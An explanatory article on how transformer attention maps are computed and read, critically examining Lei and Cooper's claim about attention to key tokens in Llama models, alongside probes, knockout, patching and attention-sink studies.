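# Attention maps in transformers: does attention to key tokens reflect knowledge the model has already encoded?

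## What is an attention map, and what is it computed from?

An attention map is a table of numbers that records, for one point inside a transformer, how strongly each token in a text draws on the others. The transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT, Gemini and Claude, and a token is the unit of text it processes. A short common word is usually one token, while longer or rarer words take several. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

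Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* and included a few attention maps in the appendix. They thought many of the patterns were related to the grammar and meaning of the sentences, and that the design might therefore have the side benefit of making models easier to interpret. Researchers have inspected such maps ever since. On one interpretation, if a model's middle layers give a lot of attention to key tokens, those layers must already have encoded the relevant concepts. Key tokens are the tokens in a prompt that carry content the answer depends on, such as the name of an element in a chemistry question. The strength of this inference depends first on what the attention weights are computed from.

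### One token through one layer

Given the prompt "The chemical symbol for gold is", a competent model continues with "Au". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. The prediction comes from the last position, which holds the token "is", so that is the token to track.

The model first looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This initial vector does not depend on context. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river. In the original transformer design, the model also adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The result then passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it.

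A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Here, hᵢˡ is the hidden state of position i after layer l, and hᵢ⁰ is the vector that enters the first layer. Interpretability papers also call a hidden state an activation or a representation, and they call the sequence of hidden states at one position across layers the residual stream. The formulas below follow the description of decoder-only models, the standard type of language model, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors that current models apply before each step.

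Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel; Vaswani and colleagues used eight. Each head has its own learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and it multiplies the incoming hidden states by them:

qᵢ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ W_Q  kⱼ = hⱼˡ⁻¹ W_K  vⱼ = hⱼˡ⁻¹ W_V

The query, key and value vectors are each the product of a hidden state and a matrix. The usual shorthand is that a query expresses what a position looks for, a key what a position is matched on, and a value what it passes on. The term "key vector" is unrelated to "key token", since every token has a key vector in every head.

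For the position of "is", the head now takes the dot product of its query with the key of each position, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The division keeps the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in each query and key. If those entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a range where training hardly changes the weights.

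Before the softmax comes the causal mask. A language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so the head sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity wherever position j comes later than position i. The softmax then turns the scores of each position into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over all positions m. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get zero weight. Each aᵢⱼ is an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights from any one position sum to 1. Saying that position i "attends to" position j means only that aᵢⱼ is well above zero.

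With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the length of a hidden state:

output of the head at i = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the old hidden state. The feed-forward part then takes the new vector, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result in turn. If aᵢˡ (with a single index) stands for the total from the heads and mᵢˡ for the feed-forward result, the whole layer comes to:

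hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

The feed-forward part handles each position separately, so information about "gold" can reach the position of "is" only through attention. The feed-forward part can, however, add information that the text does not contain. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, the incoming vector has a strong component for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the feed-forward weights add a component for "in San Francisco". After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

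### A worked example

Real heads use vectors with dozens of entries (64 in the original transformer), but two entries are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a text has three tokens. In one head, the third token's query is (2, 0), and the keys of the three tokens are, in order, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with (2, 0) | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
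|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.19 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.77 |

The exponentials add up to 22.03, and dividing each by that total gives the weights, which sum to 1 apart from rounding. Most of the third token's attention goes to itself, which the mask allows.

The second entry of each key did not affect the scores, because the query has a zero there. In general, a key's entries have no effect where the query is zero, however large they are. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three would not change the weights. A weight of 0.77 therefore shows that the third token matched the query better than the other two did, but not whether it matched well.

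The weights 0.19, 0.05 and 0.77 were computed without the value vectors. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the weighted sum is about (0.95, 0.86). Changing them changes the sum but not the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021; quoted in McCormick, 2025) therefore describes a head as two largely independent computations. Queries and keys determine the attention pattern, while values and the output matrix determine what a token contributes if it receives attention. An attention map shows only the pattern, which is one reason a token's weight can differ from its contribution.

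### Reading a map, and averaging several

Do the same calculation for every position, write the weights in rows, and the result is the attention map of that head for that text. If all three tokens in the example happened to have the query (2, 0), the map would be:

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| from token 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

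Each row of the map shows how much one position attends to the position in each column. The causal mask leaves the upper right corner empty. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) treats each cell as a weighted link from the hidden state of the row's position to that of the column's position, both taken from the previous layer. Published maps usually show the weights as colours. For a question like the one about gold, the last row matters most because the prediction comes from that position, and the cell of interest is where that row meets the "gold" column.

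Reading down a column needs more care, because early tokens have an advantage in every causal model. Token 1 averages 0.66 in its column and token 3 only 0.26, although token 3 matches the query much better. Token 1 receives all the attention in row 1 and shares it with only one other token in row 2, so its shares there are bound to be large. This effect is separate from attention sinks, which are positions (usually the first token) that receive much attention although they carry little content.

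For each prompt, a transformer produces one attention map per head per layer. The small model that Liang and Pan (2026) study in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* has three layers with two heads each, so it produces six maps. Large models produce too many to inspect one by one, so researchers average them.

Averaging the attention maps of all the heads in a layer gives another map whose rows sum to 1, but it hides differences between the heads. Suppose one head out of eight gives "gold" a weight of 0.80 and the other seven give it 0.02 each. The average is about 0.12, the same as if all eight heads had given it 0.12. A researcher who sees only the average cannot tell whether one head attends strongly to "gold" or all eight attend to it weakly.

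Averaging over prompts is also difficult because position 5 may be "gold" in one prompt and "the" in another. A study can write all prompts to a fixed template, or it can group positions by role (for instance, all tokens of the subject), as Geva and colleagues do. Prompt length also matters. An even spread over 10 tokens gives each a weight of 0.10, and over 100 tokens it gives each 0.01, so the same weight can be low in a short prompt and high in a long one. If a key word takes four tokens, the result also depends on whether the study adds up their weights or takes the mean.

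Averaging over layers as well removes the differences between layers, which are needed to test a claim about intermediate layers. Studies of depth therefore tend to keep the layers separate and plot one number for each, such as the mean attention weight from the last position to the key tokens.

### What follows from the architecture

Layer l computes its queries and keys by applying learned matrices, which are the same for every prompt, to the hidden states that layer l−1 outputs. The formulas therefore imply that attention at any layer after the first always depends on representations built by earlier layers. This is true of a head that tracks the meaning of "gold", a head that attends to whatever token came last, and any head in an untrained network with random weights. So this dependence alone is not evidence that the earlier states contain knowledge.

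Beckmann and Queloz point out that a head can draw on other positions only at its own depth. At layer 15, the position of "is" attends to "gold" based on the hidden state that "gold" had after layer 14. If the model doesn't add the information that gold is a metal until layer 20, no map from layer 15 can reflect it. Because of the mask, the hidden state of "gold" may already contain information from the preceding words, "The chemical symbol for", but never from "is", which comes later. Each weight also depends on two hidden states, so a high weight on "gold" may be due as much to information the position of "is" has taken from "chemical symbol" as to anything stored at "gold".

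A hidden state is the sum of the initial vector and everything that the heads and feed-forward parts have added so far. Multiplication by W_K distributes over a sum, so (if one treats layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling) the key of "gold" is also a sum, with one piece from each source. Queries split up in the same way, and the score is the sum of the products of each query piece with each key piece. Ferrando and colleagues use the terms Q-composition and K-composition for cases where the output of an earlier head enters a later head's query or key. The formulas don't determine which pieces contribute most to the score. A head in the middle of the stack might get nearly all of its score from the initial vector of "gold", and its attention would then depend very little on the layers in between.

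Four different heads could produce identical attention maps on this prompt, each giving "gold" a high weight for a different reason. One might respond to the token's identity, which it could do from the initial vector alone. Another might respond to position, attending to whatever comes directly before "is". (Many models since 2017 rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position can affect the score without being part of the hidden state.) A third might respond to grammar, since "gold" is the noun that completes the phrase. Only the fourth, responding to something like "this is a chemical element", would fit the idea that attention follows conceptual knowledge.

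### Three ways to test what a map leaves open

Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques for studying the inside of a model into observational ones, which read its internal states, and interventional ones, which change a state and measure the effect on the output. Attention maps and probes are observational, while attention knockout and activation patching are interventional.

A probe is a simple model, often a linear classifier, trained to predict some property of the input from hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. For the gold prompt, one could collect hidden states at the names of elements and at other nouns, train a probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on words left out of training. Success would indicate that the hidden states encode the distinction, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it would not show that the model uses it.

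Geva and colleagues proposed a method they called attention knockout, which blocks one position from attending to another. The researcher sets the score for that pair to minus infinity in every head of one layer or several neighbouring layers, then measures how much the answer's probability changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the direct link between the two positions in those layers, but information can still pass between them through a third position.

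Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends using two prompts that differ only in the detail being studied, for example one with "gold" and one with "silver". If copying the hidden state at "silver" into the run on "gold" moves the prediction from "Au" towards "Ag", that state carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the rest of the model can use.

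## Where does the claim about already-encoded knowledge come from?

The claim comes from a February 2025 preprint of Lei and Cooper's *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, which said that intermediate layers focus on key tokens because they have already encoded conceptual knowledge. The paper, published in October 2025, examines how Llama, Meta's family of openly available language models, represents the chemical elements. Lei and Cooper chose the elements because training text mentions them often and because their properties are well defined and measurable.

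The preprint had two kinds of evidence to connect: an attention map showing which tokens the model attended to, and a series of probes showing what its hidden states encoded.

### The attention map

Lei and Cooper made the map using Meta-Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Every prompt followed the template "In the periodic table of elements, the [attribute] of [element] is". They used 50 elements and two attributes, period (the element's row in the periodic table) and group (its column), for a total of 100 prompts. For magnesium, the right answers are period 3 and group 2. At each layer, they took the attention weight from "is" to each other token and averaged it over all heads, then over the prompts.

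In the intermediate layers, the token "is" attended noticeably more to the attribute and the element than to other tokens. In the later layers, except the last, its attention was more even. The preprint's text did not specify which layers were intermediate or give values for the attention weights, which appear only in a heatmap and line plots. The preprint interpreted the pattern as a shift from the tokens that matter most for the output to the wider context. However, it also reported higher entropy in the intermediate layers, which normally means that attention is more widely spread there.

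The preprint called this analysis preliminary. The study's code repository, *LLM knowledge representation*, also lists it under preliminary work, next to dataset generation.

In this template the element always comes directly before "is", so a response to chemical elements would look the same on the map as a response to position. The template "[element]'s [attribute] is" would have separated the two, because it puts the attribute directly before "is". Lei and Cooper used that template for their probes, but not for the map.

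### The probes

In the published article, Lei and Cooper probe Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. None of these is the model behind the attention map, though Llama 3.1 8B is a close relative. The prompts use 11 templates in which the answer comes next, such as "The atomic number of Al is". Lei and Cooper used only the first 50 elements because the 7B model sometimes got facts about heavier ones wrong. Each attribute therefore has 550 prompts, and each prompt gives one hidden state per layer, taken from the last token.

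For each layer and attribute, they trained a linear support vector regression, a method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state plus a constant. The attributes were atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity, period and group. They used 5-fold cross-validation: divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the remaining one, and rotate until every part has served as the test. The score is

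R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. The atomic numbers from 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of about 14.4, so an R² of 0.98 still leaves a typical error of about 2.

R² was high in the intermediate layers, sometimes higher than in the final layers. Lei and Cooper concluded that the models encode numerical knowledge before the final output stage. They did not expect an R² of 1, since the vectors a model uses for the number tokens do not lie exactly on a line. When they fitted a linear model to approximations of those vectors for the numbers 1 to 50, R² was 0.98.

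Period and group are also categories, so Lei and Cooper trained classifiers on them too. Accuracy in the intermediate layers was about 0.7 for period and 0.6 for group, compared with about 1.0 for both in the final layers. Most of the mistakes at layer 40 of the 80-layer model were close to the correct answer. On broad distinctions, such as metal versus non-metal, the intermediate layers did as well as the final ones or better.

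They also applied the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The correct number ranked high only in the later layers. The middle layers thus hold an approximate value that a trained probe can extract, well before the layers where the model's own output step would produce the right token.

How much the R² scores show about chemistry depends on how the prompts were divided into the five parts. If the split was random, a test prompt about magnesium would have, on average, 8 of the other 10 magnesium prompts in its training data. Lei and Cooper found, in a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, that prompts about the same element cluster tightly in the middle layers, whatever the template. A probe could therefore map the magnesium cluster to the number it was trained to output for magnesium.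 Hidden states in the 70B model have over 8,000 entries, more than enough for a linear probe to assign an arbitrary number to each of 50 clusters. A high R² would then show that the hidden state at "is" encodes the element's identity, but little about whether it encodes the element's properties.

Keeping all prompts about an element in the same part would prevent this. The article's description of the method mentions 5-fold cross-validation but not whether these prompts were kept together. The plotted results include a random baseline, but its usefulness as a check depends on how the random numbers were assigned. A low score would rule the problem out if each element received one random number for all its prompts. If each prompt received its own number, the score would be low whether or not the problem existed.

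### Attributes the prompt does not mention

Lei and Cooper also tested whether a hidden state encodes properties that the prompt doesn't mention. They trained probes to predict one attribute, such as an element's group, from prompts about another. They picked six pairs of attributes without a direct linear relationship, so that a probe could not simply infer one from the other. The published article adds a third condition, in which the probe uses the hidden state at the element token itself, before the prompt names any attribute.

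The probes detected the attribute in all three conditions. In the early layers, they did best at the element token. Around the middle layers, prompts about a different attribute scored higher than the element token alone, which Lei and Cooper had not expected. They suggest that related attributes are entangled at this depth. From about 60% of the depth onwards, prompts that asked for the right attribute scored highest, followed by the element token and then prompts about a different attribute. The gap between prompts for the right and wrong attributes widened significantly with depth in 14 of 15 combinations of model and attribute.

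A simpler process than the "conceptual knowledge" in the original explanation would also produce these results, in which the model seems to represent more than the question requires. When "is" attends to "magnesium", the head passes on a value vector, which is a linear function of magnesium's entire hidden state. If that state contains the group, atomic mass and electronegativity, the vector can carry some information about each, whichever one the prompt is about.

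### Replacing the hidden state of an element

The most direct experiment in the study is an intervention on Llama 3.1 70B that tests whether the hidden states of the elements have a geometric layout the model can use. One candidate is a three-dimensional spiral. Atomic number increases along the spiral, and the angle repeats with a period of 18, the number of columns in the periodic table.

The procedure leaves out one element at a time. Take magnesium:

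1. Collect the hidden states of the other 49 elements at layer 20 and compress them to 30 dimensions.
2. Fit a linear map from the compressed states to the elements' positions on the spiral.
3. Start from the average of the 49 states, and use the map in reverse to calculate which state would correspond to magnesium's position.
4. Run the model on "In the periodic table, the atomic number of [element]", replace the hidden state of the last token at layer 20 with the calculated one, and see which number the model produces.

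The calculated state does not use magnesium's real hidden state, so the objection about the cross-validation does not apply. Lei and Cooper count a prediction as successful if it is within 2 of the true atomic number. A uniformly random guess between 1 and 50 would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Layout (r = atomic number, θ = angle) | Predictions within 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral that widens, (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | 72% | 0.82 |
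| Spiral of constant width, (cos θ, sin θ, r) | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Straight line, r | 38% | 0.89 |
| Constant-width spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 |
| Straight line with shuffled atomic numbers | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, with prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

The spirals do best by the measure Lei and Cooper chose, the share of answers within 2 of the correct value, and shuffling the atomic numbers brings that result down to chance. The straight line does best by R². A few large errors lower R² sharply, whereas the share within 2 counts an error of 3 the same as an error of 30, so the spirals are more often nearly right but their misses are probably larger. Support for the spiral in particular therefore depends on the measure, but by both measures the model's answer responds to a state built from the element's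 place in an orderly layout.

In this experiment the prompt ends with the element, so the replaced state belongs to a key token. The experiment is therefore better evidence about key tokens than the probes at "is". It also comes closest to testing the original claim, because it changes what the model has encoded about an element and measures the effect on the predicted number. But the results include no attention weights. Recording how strongly later positions attended to the replaced state would have shown whether attention depends on what is encoded there.

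### Which came first?

The preprint's explanation requires the model to encode the knowledge first and attend to the key tokens as a result. But at the position the probes read, the process has to start with attention to the key tokens.

In the template used for the attention map, "is" comes directly after the element, so information about the element can reach "is" only if an attention head at "is" attends to the element's tokens. Before that, the hidden state of "is" is the same for magnesium as for tin, apart from small effects of position when one name takes more tokens than the other. A probe on that state could do no better than predict the average, which gives an R² of 0. A high R² at "is" therefore results partly from attention to the element, so it cannot have caused that attention.

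Knowledge encoded at "is" could still be a cause of attention in later layers. If the hidden state of "is" after layer 11 already contains information about magnesium, its query in layer 12 may match magnesium's key better, which would increase attention to magnesium. Attention and encoding would then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The formulas allow this, but the probe results can't distinguish it from a one-way process in which heads attend to the element for some other reason and knowledge builds up at "is" as a by-product.

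Comparing the timing of the two curves would not show whether attention supplied the information. A head that gives magnesium a weight of only 0.05 still adds a twentieth of magnesium's value vector to its output, and a linear probe can scale that contribution up by a factor of 20. R² at "is" could therefore climb several layers before the average attention weight peaks, even if the information came through attention.

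The explanation also doesn't account for why attention to the key tokens falls in the later layers, since period and group can still be classified almost perfectly from the final layers. If encoding this knowledge were enough to make a layer attend to the key tokens, the later layers should attend to them too. The model may have already copied what it needs from those tokens by then. But that would explain attention by what the model still has to retrieve, whereas the preprint explains it by what the model has already encoded.

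Lei and Cooper did not test statistically whether the attention and R² curves rise and fall together, although they ran trend tests on several of their probe results. A correlation would be weak evidence in any case, because any two smooth curves over 32 layers will correlate if both peak in the middle. A more serious problem is that the study deliberately covers only knowledge that the models reliably have, so it offers no comparison with prompts for which the knowledge is missing.

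### What remained in the published article

The journal Digital Discovery received Lei and Cooper's article on 20 August 2025 and published it on 14 October, according to the publisher's record. The main text has only one sentence about attention and refers to an appendix for the statistics. According to that sentence, the middle layers focus tightly on the factual token, while later layers spread their attention over a wider context. The main text therefore still includes the observation from February, but no longer attributes it to knowledge the layers have already encoded.

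The sentence now supports a different argument, namely that the wording of a prompt has more influence in later layers. The main evidence is a comparison between prompts such as "The atomic number of Al is" and questions such as "What is the atomic number of Al?", where the model usually begins its answer with a word like "The". From 60% of the model's depth onwards, probes did progressively worse on the questions relative to the other prompts. This trend was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of model and attribute. The article describes the spread of attention over more of the prompt only as consistent with this argument.

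The article still describes numerical knowledge as "already encoded" in the intermediate layers, meaning encoded before the final output stage. The probes can support that claim, subject to the question about the cross-validation. However, probes at the last token cannot establish that the knowledge was encoded before the model attended to the key tokens.

A conference version, *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?*, has almost the same abstract as the article, and that abstract does not mention attention. Neither version withdraws or comments on the February explanation. *LayerCake* (2025), a paper on reducing factual errors, describes a similar shift of attention towards conceptual tokens in intermediate layers. The evidence for the pattern therefore does not come only from work on the periodic table, but how to explain the pattern is still an open question.

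### Presence, use and steering

The claim that "the layers have already encoded the knowledge" can mean that the knowledge is present at the key tokens, that the model uses it for the answer, or that it steers attention towards those tokens. Each could be true without the others. For example, the hidden state of "magnesium" might contain the group number, while a head at "is" attends to "magnesium" only because it is the preceding token. That head might still copy the group number and so determine the answer. Or the knowledge might steer attention to "magnesium" while the value vector passes on very little of it.

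**Presence** is a claim about the hidden state at the element token. Lei and Cooper's additional probe recovers attribute information from that position, and their intervention shows that a state placed there can change the answer. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg studied the same question causally in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, using repeated patching to search for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity's representation before the model can retrieve a given attribute. These layers often had gaps between them. The result supports the idea that the model computes attributes at the entity's own position, but it also makes it hard to say when an attribute is "already encoded", since there may be no single layer at which the computation is complete.

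**Use** concerns what happens after a head has attended to a token. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) traces how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answer questions with several correct answers. In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject, and the feed-forward layers then promote all the possible answers. In the late layers, both attention and the feed-forward layers suppress answers that the model has already given. The middle-layer result fits the attention map well, because the key token receives attention where the model fetches information from it. The late-layer result shows that maps need careful reading, because attention to an earlier answer can help make that answer less likely.

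In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz tested at which layers a model still depends on earlier tokens. In four models and on four tasks, they replaced the hidden states of previous tokens with random vectors from a chosen layer onwards. When they did this in the top part of the model, performance often fell only slightly. By that depth, the position that produces the answer seems to hold most of the necessary information already. This would explain why attention to key tokens can decline in the later layers without harming the answer, without assuming that the model attended to those tokens because of knowledge it had already encoded.

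The word "because" in the preprint implies that encoded knowledge **steers** attention, but none of these experiments measures that. Knowledge could steer attention through the query at "is" or through the key at "magnesium". To test the key, one could remove the part of magnesium's hidden state that marks it as an element, leave the prompt unchanged, and measure the attention from "is" in the next layer. Removing a random part of the same size would serve as the control. If attention fell only in the first case, the encoded category would be steering it. If attention stayed the same in both cases, the head would be responding to something else, such as the token's position or identity, even if a probe could find chemical knowledge in the hidden state.

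## Do intermediate layers concentrate on key tokens?

Lei and Cooper's February 2025 preprint, *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, bases its attention map on one model, one template and two attributes. *LayerCake* uses a different model and a much wider range of questions, and it also finds that attention to content words rises in the middle layers. This rise does not mean that content words receive most of the attention, because the first token of a text often receives more than all of them together.

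### Content words in Llama 2

*LayerCake* analyzed attention in LLaMA 2-7B, a 32-layer model, to choose the layers at which its method for reducing factual errors should intervene. The analysis used the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and sorted each question's tokens into conceptual, functional and punctuation groups. In "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the conceptual tokens are "most", "popular", "sport" and "Japan", and the functional tokens are "what", "is", "the" and "in". The punctuation group contains the question mark and the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker with no content that precedes the text.

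At each layer, the study added up the attention weights from the first token of the answer to each group, then averaged the totals over all questions. Functional tokens received little attention at any depth. The other two groups changed with depth as follows, with layers numbered from 0:

| Layers | Name in *LayerCake* | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Structural encoding | Punctuation receives the most attention |
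| 5–16 | Semantic grounding | The share of conceptual tokens gradually rises |
| 17–27 | Semantic consolidation | The share of conceptual tokens falls |
| 28–31 | Final prediction | The share of conceptual tokens rises again |

This broadly agrees with Lei and Cooper's map. They also described the final layer as an exception to the later pattern, which parallels the rise at the end. The names of the stages are not further evidence, because *LayerCake* derived the stages from the attention curves and did not separately test what the layers do.

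The two studies measured attention to different groups of tokens and from different positions. Conceptual tokens are a broader group than key tokens because they include all the content words of a question, whether or not the answer depends on them. Lei and Cooper measured attention from "is", the position that predicts the answer, while *LayerCake* measured it from the first token of the answer, such as "Baseball". If this description is literal, the model has already chosen the word by that position, and attention from there helps to predict what follows "Baseball".

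### What happens when the attention is blocked

*LayerCake* also tested whether the tokens that gain attention at a given depth are the ones that matter there. It applied attention knockout to one group of tokens at a time, throughout one of the four stages, so the softmax divided all the attention among the remaining tokens. It then measured the drop in accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

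Blocking attention in layers 0–4 lowered accuracy the most, even though that stage has only five layers and the next has twelve. Conceptual tokens gain attention at a different depth, and blocking them lowered accuracy less than blocking punctuation did. Blocking functional tokens made little difference.

The punctuation group includes the beginning-of-sequence token, so the larger drop from blocking this group doesn't show that commas matter more than content words. In *LayerCake*'s example, the beginning-of-sequence token receives strong attention at nearly every layer. If this token has a weight of 0.80, blocking it makes each remaining weight five times as large, because weights that added up to 0.20 must now add up to 1. Blocking conceptual tokens with a combined weight of 0.10 would increase the other weights by only a ninth. *LayerCake* suggests that losing the beginning-of-sequence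 token may explain the larger drop. Blocking that token and the ordinary punctuation marks separately would show whether it does.

Depth is another complication, because interventions in early layers might do more harm whichever tokens they target. A disturbance in layer 2 passes through 29 more layers before it reaches the output.

The results of the error-reduction method are more favourable to conceptual tokens. The method runs the model twice, once normally and once with some attention blocked, and treats the blocked run as a source of typical mistakes. With p for the normal probability of a word and p′ for its probability in the blocked run, the new score is

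(1 + α) log p − log p′

where α is an adjustable constant. Words that become more likely when attention is blocked lose out. The table gives the results on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model ranks the best answer first, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to true answers. Without the method, LLaMA 2-7B scores 34.18 and 60.44.

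| Layers with blocked attention | MC1, conceptual | MC1, punctuation | MC2, conceptual | MC2, punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 31.01 | 36.20 | 60.10 | 66.93 |
| 5–16 | 37.72 | 32.25 | 62.87 | 64.15 |
| 17–27 | 29.49 | 24.18 | 50.85 | 59.71 |
| 28–31 | 29.24 | 25.82 | 47.21 | 57.08 |
| 0–31 | 33.67 | 29.75 | 64.38 | 62.22 |

On MC1, only two settings beat the unmodified model: blocking punctuation in layers 0–4 and blocking conceptual tokens in layers 5–16. Each group stands out in the attention curves at those same depths. The MC2 results match the curves less closely. Blocking conceptual tokens in every layer works better than blocking them in layers 5–16 alone, and within layers 5–16, blocking punctuation works better than blocking conceptual tokens. The method also works best when the blocked run makes mistakes the model is already inclined to make, and blocking tokens that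 are essential to an answer might not produce that kind of mistake.

### Earlier studies of attention by layer

Researchers had noticed meaningful patterns in middle layers by 2019, but described them as grammatical. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) summarises two studies from that year. Vig and Belinkov found that attention in a transformer language model followed grammatical relations most closely in the middle layers. Early layers tended to focus on position, and deeper layers on longer-distance relationships. Clark and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes text in both directions at once. Some of its heads attended to a fixed offset, such as the previous token, and others followed one particular grammatical relation.

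These findings suggest that both key tokens in Lei and Cooper's map could stand out in the middle layers without any contribution from chemical knowledge. In the prompt "In the periodic table of elements, the group of magnesium is", the attribute, "group", is the subject of the verb "is". From "is", a head that links verbs to their subjects would attend to "group", and a previous-token head would attend to the element, "magnesium".

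In 2023, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, in *Opening the Black Box*, looked for the same kind of pattern in tasks where anyone can work out which tokens matter. They fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on nested expressions such as

[MAX 2 3 [MIN 1 5 6 1 2] 1 [FIRST 1 4 2] 8]

Here both inner brackets evaluate to 1, so the maximum is 8. On a simplified set of such expressions, each 200 to 400 tokens long, the model answered 95.1% correctly.

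In layers 1 to 4 of BERT, tokens attended to their neighbours and ignored the brackets. In layers 5 and 6, numbers attended to the operator of their own bracket, with some exceptions. From layer 7 onwards, most of the attention went to the correct answer. The pattern was clearest in layer 10, where the tokens with the most attention tended to be the results of the inner brackets. BERT therefore concentrated on key tokens in the second half of its layers, whereas the rise in Llama 2 had mostly ended by the middle layers. The depth seems to vary with the model and the task.

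This task comes closer than the periodic table to requiring attention to depend on earlier computation. Whether 8 is the answer depends on the operators and the other numbers, so a head that reliably picks out the answer must use something earlier layers have computed. The examples do not quite prove that this happens, because a head that attended mostly to large digits would often be right about MAX. The result also does not concern stored knowledge, because the answer is in the input.

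Ballout and colleagues also trained BERT to name the winner of a finished game of noughts and crosses. It got every game right, but its attention weights did not show the two-dimensional patterns that decide the game. A model can therefore have the relevant information even when the pattern is missing from its attention maps.

Before drawing their maps, they hid the special tokens that BERT adds to its input and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. Those tokens often receive much of the attention but contribute little to the output. In language models such as Llama, the first token behaves similarly, and a study's findings can depend on how it treats that token.

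### Why the first token takes so much attention

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle very long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but found that the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

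Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, nearly as good, so their effect came almost entirely from their position at the start rather than their content. Xiao and colleagues traced this to the softmax. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head with no good match must still place its attention somewhere. The first tokens suit this purpose because every later position can attend to them.

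Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that behave this way. They took texts of 64 tokens and said that a head has a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over all positions, exceeds 0.3. Perfectly even attention would give the first token an average of about 0.07. They ran the same count on random sequences of tokens:

| Model | Heads with a sink, ordinary text | Heads with a sink, random tokens |
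|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% |

Random tokens have no meaning to concentrate on, and most heads still had a sink.

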